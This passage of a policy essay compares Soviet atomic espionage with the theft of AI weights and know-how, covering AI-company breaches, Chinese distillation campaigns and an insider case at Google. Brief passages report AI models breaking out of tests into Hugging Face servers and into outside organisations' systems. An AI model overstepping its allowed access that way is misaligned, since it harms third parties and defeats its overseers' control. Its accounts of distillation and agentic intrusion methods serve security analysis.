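The last of these forecasts came five days before the test. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* found that ORE analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date three weeks after the bomb had exploded and three days before President Truman announced the test.

Gordin observes that people who knew more secrets tended to predict a later date for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew that a trust under his control held 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Most of the physicists didn't know this, and they based their estimates mainly on the physics, which they knew their Soviet colleagues could do.

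ORE also relied on its belief that the Soviets were short of uranium, and kept that belief despite good evidence against it. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure is useful for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts noticed that this implied two large reactors, but they had estimated Soviet uranium reserves from pre-war geological surveys, and the estimate was too low to supply two such reactors. They kept the estimate and concluded that the programme was going badly.

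They gave no weight to espionage either. Steury found that in July 1950, months after a British court sent Fuchs to prison, ORE still saw no benefit to the Soviets from spying.

The Soviet leaders thought their bomb project was behind schedule. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the American memorandum of July 1948, reported that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947.

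A government that planned around ORE's most probable date would have believed it had almost four years left when its monopoly ended. This is a serious problem for any plan that involves using up a lead, because the leader has to know how much is left. Undetected espionage shortens the lead and also causes the leader to overestimate it.

### How much time the spies saved

The congressional study of 1951 estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It reasoned that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least that much further along. Much of that time would have been saved by avoiding mistakes. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method, and after the war it used gaseous diffusion almost exclusively. Fuchs could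 tell the Soviets which method to choose. But this reasoning applies to a country with plenty of uranium and undamaged factories, and the Soviet Union had neither.

Ord reports that estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviets are often between one and two years. The historian Richard Rhodes chose two, mainly because the Soviets learned about the plutonium route in March 1943. Without espionage, they would have learned about it in August 1945, when the American government published an official account of its project. Two years may be too high, since Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could do little with the early warning. The project was still so small in May 1945 that he and Beria asked for only 400 more people for his laboratory. Stalin didn't make the bomb a top priority until two weeks after Hiroshima.

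Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* suggests that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so espionage would have saved it 16 to 40 months. A Carnegie Corporation account (1995) gives Holloway's estimate only as months or even years. It also quotes a letter in which Kurchatov credited espionage with "very important guidelines for our research".

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviets. They didn't entirely trust the stolen documents, so their scientists repeated the work. Most of the labour in building a bomb goes into making the nuclear fuel, and the Soviets had to work out most of that process themselves, though spies sent some information about it. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows what Soviet physicists would have discovered anyway, and partly because finishing the design sooner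 saves no time if the fuel isn't ready.

If espionage saved the Soviets one year, the American lead would have been 61 months without it, and the spies cut that lead by a fifth. If espionage saved them 40 months, the top of Holloway's range, the spies cut the lead by a little under half. In the earlier example, the theft of a trained AI model cut a 12-month lead by three-quarters at once.

### Plans without uranium

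When the war ended, the Soviet leaders had detailed information about the American bomb but didn't know where they would get the uranium for their own. The American plutonium programme had used about 500 tonnes. Soviet search parties in Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started in December 1946. That is about the same as the lowest estimates of the time saved by all the spies, though Kurchatov's figure covers only the reactor.

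The Soviet uranium supply improved in 1946, when the Soviets found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains in their zone of Germany. Soviet ore sometimes contained as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium, compared with at least 50 percent in the high-grade ore the Americans controlled. The Soviets made up for this with labour, and by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. According to The New York Review of Books, the miners in Central Asia included prisoners, few of whom ever went free.

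The Soviet Union also had difficulty building the industry it needed to make a bomb. Problems with its first plutonium production reactor shut the reactor down for a year. Fuchs had supplied extensive figures on gaseous diffusion, but the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, about seven years after he worked on the process. Even the plutonium bomb took four years from Stalin's decision to make it a top priority, compared with three and a half years, by Gordin's count, for the Americans, who had nobody to copy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Soviets, whose country the war had devastated, but it suggests that a thief with good plans can still need as long as the inventor if it has to build the industry first.

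The plans did help with the shortage in one way, by letting the Soviets use a cheaper fuel. A uranium bomb is easy to design, but its fuel is very expensive to make. A plutonium bomb is much harder to design, but the American plutonium process cost about a third as much as the uranium one. Copying the implosion design let the Soviets use plutonium two years before they had any enriched uranium. A rival short of one input will most value stolen know-how that reduces its need for that input.

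The shortage also didn't last. Before the war uranium had few uses and nobody had looked hard for it, so 97 percent of the known supply was a much smaller share of all the uranium in the ground. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets most but underestimated how much Stalin could force a ruined economy to produce.

### Uranium and chips

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses Los Alamos as a comparison, and Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. For espionage, the comparison works best for algorithmic insights, because in both cases much of the valuable knowledge is in the heads of people who need it for their jobs, and a rival needs a scarce physical input before it can use what it learns. AI companies have less control over their staff than the wartime army laboratory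 had, and that laboratory still lost its most important design to Soviet spies.

Chips are probably harder to replace than uranium was. A government can find more uranium by sending out enough prospectors, but it has to manufacture chips, and forced labour does little to speed that up. But the United States has less control over chips than it had over uranium. RAND put the American share of computing capacity at 77 percent, well below Groves's share of known uranium, and a rival can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. A small supply of chips is also more useful, because a few suitable chips can run a few copies of a stolen model, while half the plutonium needed for a bomb is not enough to build one.

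The comparison fails for model weights because a weights file is a finished product, not a plan for one. Beria had a detailed plan of the bomb in October 1945 and still waited almost four years for the explosion, whereas stolen weights work as soon as the thief runs them on suitable chips. The closest atomic equivalent was the enriched uranium that Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, gave to a Soviet officer. These laboratory samples were far too small for a bomb and the Soviets couldn't copy them, but a thief can copy a model any number of times. Kurchatov's scientists also had to repeat the research to check that the stolen information was genuine, while a thief can check a model by using it.

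Ord argues that a company planning to build powerful AI first and make it safe just before it becomes generally intelligent would have almost no lead left for safety work. Even with security as good as at Los Alamos, Ord expects key ideas to leak within two months to two years. Those leak times fit the historical record, but the United States kept a four-year lead even though its bomb design leaked within months. Ord's conclusion holds for a company whose lead consists mainly of ideas, or whose weights leak as well. But a company with far more chips than its rivals could lose its ideas just as quickly and still have time for safety work.

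## Breaches at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders have gained access to systems at OpenAI and Anthropic several times since 2023. In the publicly known cases, they reached staff conversations, unpublished documents, personnel records and a model that Anthropic had held back from general release. Nobody has shown that any of these outsiders copied a model's weights, but the public would probably not know if a state had done so.

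### The 2023 theft from OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of how the company designs its AI from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The fullest account is The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report based on two people familiar with the incident.

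At a company meeting in April 2023, executives told the staff about the breach, but they didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives thought the culprit was acting privately, since they knew of no link to another country's government. The public found out in July 2024.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI and later wrote *Situational Awareness*, sent the board a memo after the breach. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He said that OpenAI fired him in 2024 for leaking other information, and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing.

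A hacker with no government ties can still sell or publish what he takes, so the executives' reasoning doesn't rule out that a government obtained the material. The hacker took algorithmic insights, which a rival can use without having the weights.

### Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026

In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open on the web. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company's publishing system made files public by default, and staff had failed to change the setting. The files included a draft blog post about Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced, and internal comparisons of its test results. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes plans for an invitation-only event for chief executives. Anthropic then had to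 confirm that the model existed, and called it "a step change" in performance.

A rival reading these files would have learned roughly how good the model was, but probably not how to build it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that later that month Anthropic also mistakenly published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but not the model the tool uses. Digital Watch cites a security researcher who still thought the leak would help adversaries catch up sooner.

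The next lapse gave unauthorised users access to the model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release it generally, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations were to have access. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had started using it on the day of the announcement. Someone employed by an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped them, according to The Next Web. They went on using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

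Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems or affected its own core systems. There is no sign that the group copied the weights, and querying a model does not give a user its weights. But Lohn had argued that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do, and these users could learn that by querying it. They could also have distilled the model. When more than 50 organisations have access to a restricted model, a rival needs only one careless or disloyal person at any of them, or at one of their suppliers, to gain access too.

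### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral that year. Cathedral says the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They got in through other companies' software, including programs for sales, personnel and IT (Chowdhary, 2026; Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

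Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems. It said the agents never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about much of the rest. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to a supplier's only after giving up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts could be true if Cathedral's 12-hour figure leaves out the failed attempts. Cathedral ran its test under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders probe the company's systems and report what they find, but Anthropic says Cathedral didn't disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and looked at as little data as possible.

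They also disagree about how much the intrusion matters. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, while an unnamed Trump administration official worried that if such a young company could do this, China might not be far behind. No independent party has settled the dispute, and both companies have a commercial interest in it. Cathedral has raised $160 million from investors and works for at least three federal agencies, so breaching a well-known company is good for its business, and Anthropic has customers to reassure.

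If Anthropic's account is right, it is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights, because the intruders tried the better-defended systems first and failed. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That wording leaves open how much activity the monitoring missed.

The record is worse for know-how than for weights. Cathedral's agents reached staff messages about advanced models, similar to the conversations exposed in OpenAI's 2023 breach. Dean estimates that a month's most important insights would fill only a few paragraphs, so a company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose its insights through a supplier's sales software.

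### No confirmed theft of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, but noted other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email. No confirmed case appears to have emerged since. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of a test and into the AI company Hugging Face, but this was not a confirmed weight theft. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

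The absence of a publicly known theft is more reassuring if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has already stolen a leading model. The table gives the chance they should assign after learning that no theft is publicly known.

| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Chance that a theft has happened, given no public case |
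|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

The absence of a known case is strong evidence that no theft has occurred if most thefts come to light, but almost no evidence if only one in ten does. The last row probably comes closest to describing theft by a capable state.

### How a theft could stay secret

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner has to notice the intrusion itself, and often doesn't. When Anthropic reviewed its own tests in July 2026, it found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that two of the organisations told Anthropic they hadn't detected it. A leading AI company presumably watches its systems more closely than those two did, but a state's hackers would also try harder to hide.

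A company that does notice a hack has reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. If the public never finds out, the company may suffer no consequences, even if the country does. None of the intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic described above was first made public by the victim. Anonymous sources told reporters about the 2023 theft and the use of Mythos, Fortune broke the story of the exposed files, and Cathedral disclosed the intrusion it had carried out. Both companies did, however, announce what their models had done to other organisations in July.

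Other people may know about a theft and have their own reasons for secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, runs a private channel for sharing information about threats, its director told Congress (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Several companies could therefore learn of a theft without the public hearing about it. Governments also protect their sources. The American government, for example, waited until 1995 to release the cables that exposed Theodore Hall.

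The atomic case is a good test of the argument from silence. In the summer of 1949, the public knew of no theft of the bomb design from Los Alamos, although Beria had held a detailed plan of the bomb for almost four years.

### Whether states have been holding back

Another possibility is that no state has tried very hard yet. Until recently, a stolen model may not have been worth a major operation. In 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that it would probably not do great harm if somebody else had the company's latest technology. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that selling access to a stolen model wouldn't be profitable, because a state like Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price.

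Stolen models also go out of date within months, and each theft risks exposing the spy or the software flaw that made it possible. A state with hidden access to an AI company might do better to wait for a model that can do AI research, or one that, like Mythos, can break into other systems. If so, the lack of thefts up to 2025 is poor evidence about whether later models will be stolen, and those are the models that plans that depend on a lead need to protect.

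The explanation that states have held back doesn't fit well with the idea that they have stolen models secretly, though people who worry about theft sometimes use both arguments at once. If states have held back, the weights are probably still safe. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on the clean public record, but together they don't make it more likely that a theft has already happened.

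There is better evidence that Chinese AI developers, at least, don't have the leading American weights. They have stayed about half a year behind, and they have put a lot of effort into distilling American models, which would make little sense if they already had the weights. Meserole, testifying in June 2026 for the American companies' own industry body, described distillation as a serious threat and didn't mention weight theft. This evidence covers only developers who release their models. An intelligence agency could keep a stolen model to itself and use it for hacking, and outsiders would see no change in China's public models.

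Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the known breaches. Lindner, a security expert, told Fortune (2026) that if a random online forum could get access to Mythos, China already had. China could plausibly have done what the forum did, but that doesn't mean it did. The forum also only got to use the model, and taking the weights would have been much harder.

### The case against despair

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, rejects the view of many people in AI that states will get the weights whatever companies do, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He grants that attackers need to succeed only once and can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Chinese hackers stole millions of American security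 clearance applications. Because no AI company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, none can accept security measures that halve the speed of its research.

Brundage proposes that companies focus on protecting weights and not try to protect most algorithmic secrets. The secrets are easy to remember and take a sentence or two to pass on, so trying to protect most of them would probably not be worth it. Weights are easier to protect because the files are huge and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions and get answers. A company could therefore keep the weights in something like a vault, with narrow, closely watched channels for questions and answers, and require several people to approve any transfer of the file. Losing the secrets would matter less because a rival would still need chips to use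 them.

Brundage also argues that security sometimes works, even for things in constant use. Certain cryptographic keys underpin much of the world's online commerce and would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. Nuclear states have kept their weapons secure and ready to launch. Governments could pay for some of the research that AI companies need, and companies could share the results so that none has to bear the whole cost.

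The nuclear example supports the distinction between weights and ideas better than it supports optimism about protecting weights. The United States kept its bombs but lost the design within months. But a bomb is easier to guard than a file, because a thief has to carry it away and the owner will notice it's gone. The cryptographic keys are more like weights, but they are tiny and can stay inside a single sealed device, while a large model has to run on many chips.

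The known breaches are consistent with Brundage's argument. Intruders reached messages, documents and suppliers' software, and none is known to have reached the weights. But these intruders were apparently a lone hacker, a few forum users and a startup, and a company that can keep them out may still fail to stop a state. Brundage claims only that companies could secure their weights, not that they have, and warns that work on secure AI is not keeping pace with progress in AI.

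## Copying American models through their outputs, 2024 to 2026

Even a company that keeps its weights in Brundage's vault must let customers send questions to the model and receive answers. A rival can distil the model by training its own on those answers. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but it doesn't establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

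### The accusation and the replies

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA say that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

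Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. According to the advisory, the six companies got around these restrictions by using cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another.

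The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategies. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the amount of data a company collects doesn't show how much the data improved its models.

Some of the dates don't fit either. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But three of the twelve, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they give is wrong. The mismatch doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about which American model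 helped to train which Chinese one.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, for the Associated Press). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the agency's questions. The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

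The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre, told senators that Google distils its large Gemini models into smaller, cheaper ones (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The American complaint is about using false accounts, evading access limits and building competing products with the outputs.

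### What American companies had already reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, also covers Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba.

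| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

The Alibaba exchanges averaged roughly 640,000 a day over about six weeks in spring 2026. DeepSeek, the company that first alarmed Washington, accounts for about a third of one percent of the total Anthropic counted. Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, so DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Google has also reported distillation attacks.

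Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, and Anthropic competes with all four companies.

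### How answers become abilities

The copier starts with its own model, already trained on a large body of text. It collects questions that require the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs, and sends them to the American model, the "teacher". It discards the poor answers and trains its own model, the "student", to predict the good ones one token at a time. Each training step raises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answers, so the student picks up the teacher's way of working through problems along with its phrasing. The copier then continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely.

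Developers can start copying a model with little data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model further on the resulting 10,750 examples. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports this from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to Chinese teams because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

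Answers are more useful to copiers if they include the reasoning behind them. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that American companies usually hide most of this reasoning from customers and that copiers work to extract it. In one method Anthropic describes, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which let it use Claude in reinforcement learning as well.

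Toner testified that distillation can't copy a whole model. It only lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. The student model learns from the teacher model's answers, which don't show how the American company built the teacher. The copier still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it and engineers to run the later stages. The teacher's safeguards usually don't carry over, so any dangerous abilities that do are less protected against misuse than in the original.

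A copier also can't learn skills that the seller blocks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3, a strong general model, is much weaker at hacking. Anthropic's filters stop Claude from answering advanced questions about attacks, so data taken from Claude would contain few such answers. This explanation is plausible, but Kimi K3 may instead not have caught up yet with American models, which made some of their largest gains in hacking in April 2026. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, whose developer the agencies also accuse, was no further behind on short hacking tasks than open models generally were on a broad range of tests.

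### Why better security for weights doesn't help

The measures at RAND's highest security levels control who can reach the weights and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Distillation requires neither access to the weights nor an unusual flow of data. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that data sets for distillation have contained on the order of a million prompts. A million answers of 1,000 words each would total about 6 gigabytes, a three-hundredth of the size of the weights file that Dean assumed, and would leave as ordinary paid traffic.

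A seller therefore has to recognise copiers by their behaviour. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and the three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. But proxy services mix distillation with other customers' requests, and Anthropic found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Chinese companies can also buy conversations that third parties have had with American models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to stop than direct attacks. Toner warned that filters tight enough to stop most copiers would also turn away legitimate customers.

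### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have measured the gap, though they don't all compare the same things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which developers keep on their own machines. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested, matched closed models four months older on short tasks and almost seven months older in a simulated attack on a company network.

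*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a single Chinese model.

| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
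| AISI | Open and closed models on hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Open and closed models on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models, broad index, October 2025 | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models, broad index, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, broad index, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
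| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, April 2026 | About 8 |

Estimates differ even on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed on hacking, while Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly on a broader measure.

Much of the disagreement may come from how analysts measure the lag. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points on its index and finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, yet the published lag is four months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that such differences arise because new models appear at intervals and rarely have exactly the same score. An analyst can therefore date the gap from the next better model, the next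 worse one, or a line drawn through all of them.

The size of the American lead also depends on the skill being measured. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But on Epoch AI's index, it scored 158 to Claude Fable 5's 163, a difference of a little over four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

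Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never achieved full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the American models completed 28.5.

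Small differences in benchmark scores can also be misleading. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University declared in its April 2026 AI Index that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent. A lead of a few percent can still represent months of work. According to ASIS International, the White House argued in a memo that distilled models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks, so their scores may overstate how useful they are elsewhere.

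### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, concedes that benchmarks alone can't separate China's own progress from what it copied.

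The timing of the campaigns is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the American lead over China fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024, so most of the catching up happened before the period they document, and the lead grew while the campaigns were under way. The claim could still be true, since Chinese companies may have distilled on a smaller scale earlier, and the lead might have grown more without distillation.

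The technical argument for a smaller role is that copied answers matter mostly at the start. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek had shown with a version of R1 that a model could learn to reason this way without any copied examples, though less efficiently. Lambert likewise thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, and that its share of the final result is falling as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, and so has an interest in playing the practice down. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it supports export controls and wants to explain why Chinese companies have advanced despite them.

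Lambert and the agencies also disagree about Kimi K3. The advisory says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June, at most six and a half weeks before Kimi K3, and Lambert thinks that was too late for Fable 5 to have had any effect. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day shows that a copier can collect data very quickly, but Moonshot would still have needed time to train on the data. A small contribution late in training therefore seems more likely than a decisive one.

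Published research is another, legitimate source of progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that companies with a great deal of computing power produced reasoning models and other major innovations, and considers how companies with less can keep up by replicating them. Distillation can speed this up. A team that has read how to train a reasoning model still needs examples to start from, and generating them with an American model is cheaper than paying experts to write them. The same Chinese model may benefit from both a published method and copied data, so it is hard to separate their contributions to its progress.

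A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, with and without American outputs, but only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models. Until one does, the share of their progress that comes from distillation is a guess, and the effect of cutting it off depends heavily on that share. For a rival that now stays six months behind the leader, losing distillation would double the gap in five years if distillation supplies a tenth of the rival's speed, or in one year if it supplies half.

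Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts something closer to the first case, a temporary setback that would be worst for independent developers. It argues that large Chinese technology companies have their own data and that a domestic industry would grow to supply the rest.

### Keeping a lead while selling access to it

A company that sells its best model can still expect to keep the weights, the details of how it built the model, and whatever it doesn't sell. If it uses each model internally for six months before releasing it, a copier four months behind the public models is ten months behind the company. But the company gives up six months of sales from each model, and domestic competitors may release theirs sooner.

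A developer that copies a rival's model can still overtake that rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a student model that only imitated its teacher, but reinforcement learning can take a student further. Kimi K3's coding results show that a follower can lead in a particular skill while remaining behind overall.

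Selling access is hardest to reconcile with denial, the aim of keeping others from getting a dangerous ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks when the two institutes tested it, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within two weeks of release. Once weights are public, anyone can remove the remaining safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model. AISI treats the gap of four to seven months as time for defenders to repair their systems before such abilities spread. A plan that relies on denial has to achieve its goal in about the same time, starting from the day the leader begins selling access to the ability.

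## Research know-how that leaves with people

A rival that wants to learn how a developer built its model needs internal documents or people who know, because distillation doesn't show this. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took internal documents from the company. The case has gone through a full trial, so more is known about it than about most thefts from AI companies.

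### The Google engineer

Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This know-how is more about building the machines that train models than about designing the models.

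A few weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China while still working for Google. That November he pitched it to investors in Beijing. According to The Wire China, he showed them slides stating that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build such a system.

The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* describes how Ding avoided detection. He pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which got them past the software Google used to catch data leaving its network. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building.

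Google began to find out only at the end of that year, when it heard that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as a chief executive (Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*). Its security staff then checked the camera footage and saw the colleague with the badge. This was 19 months after the first upload.

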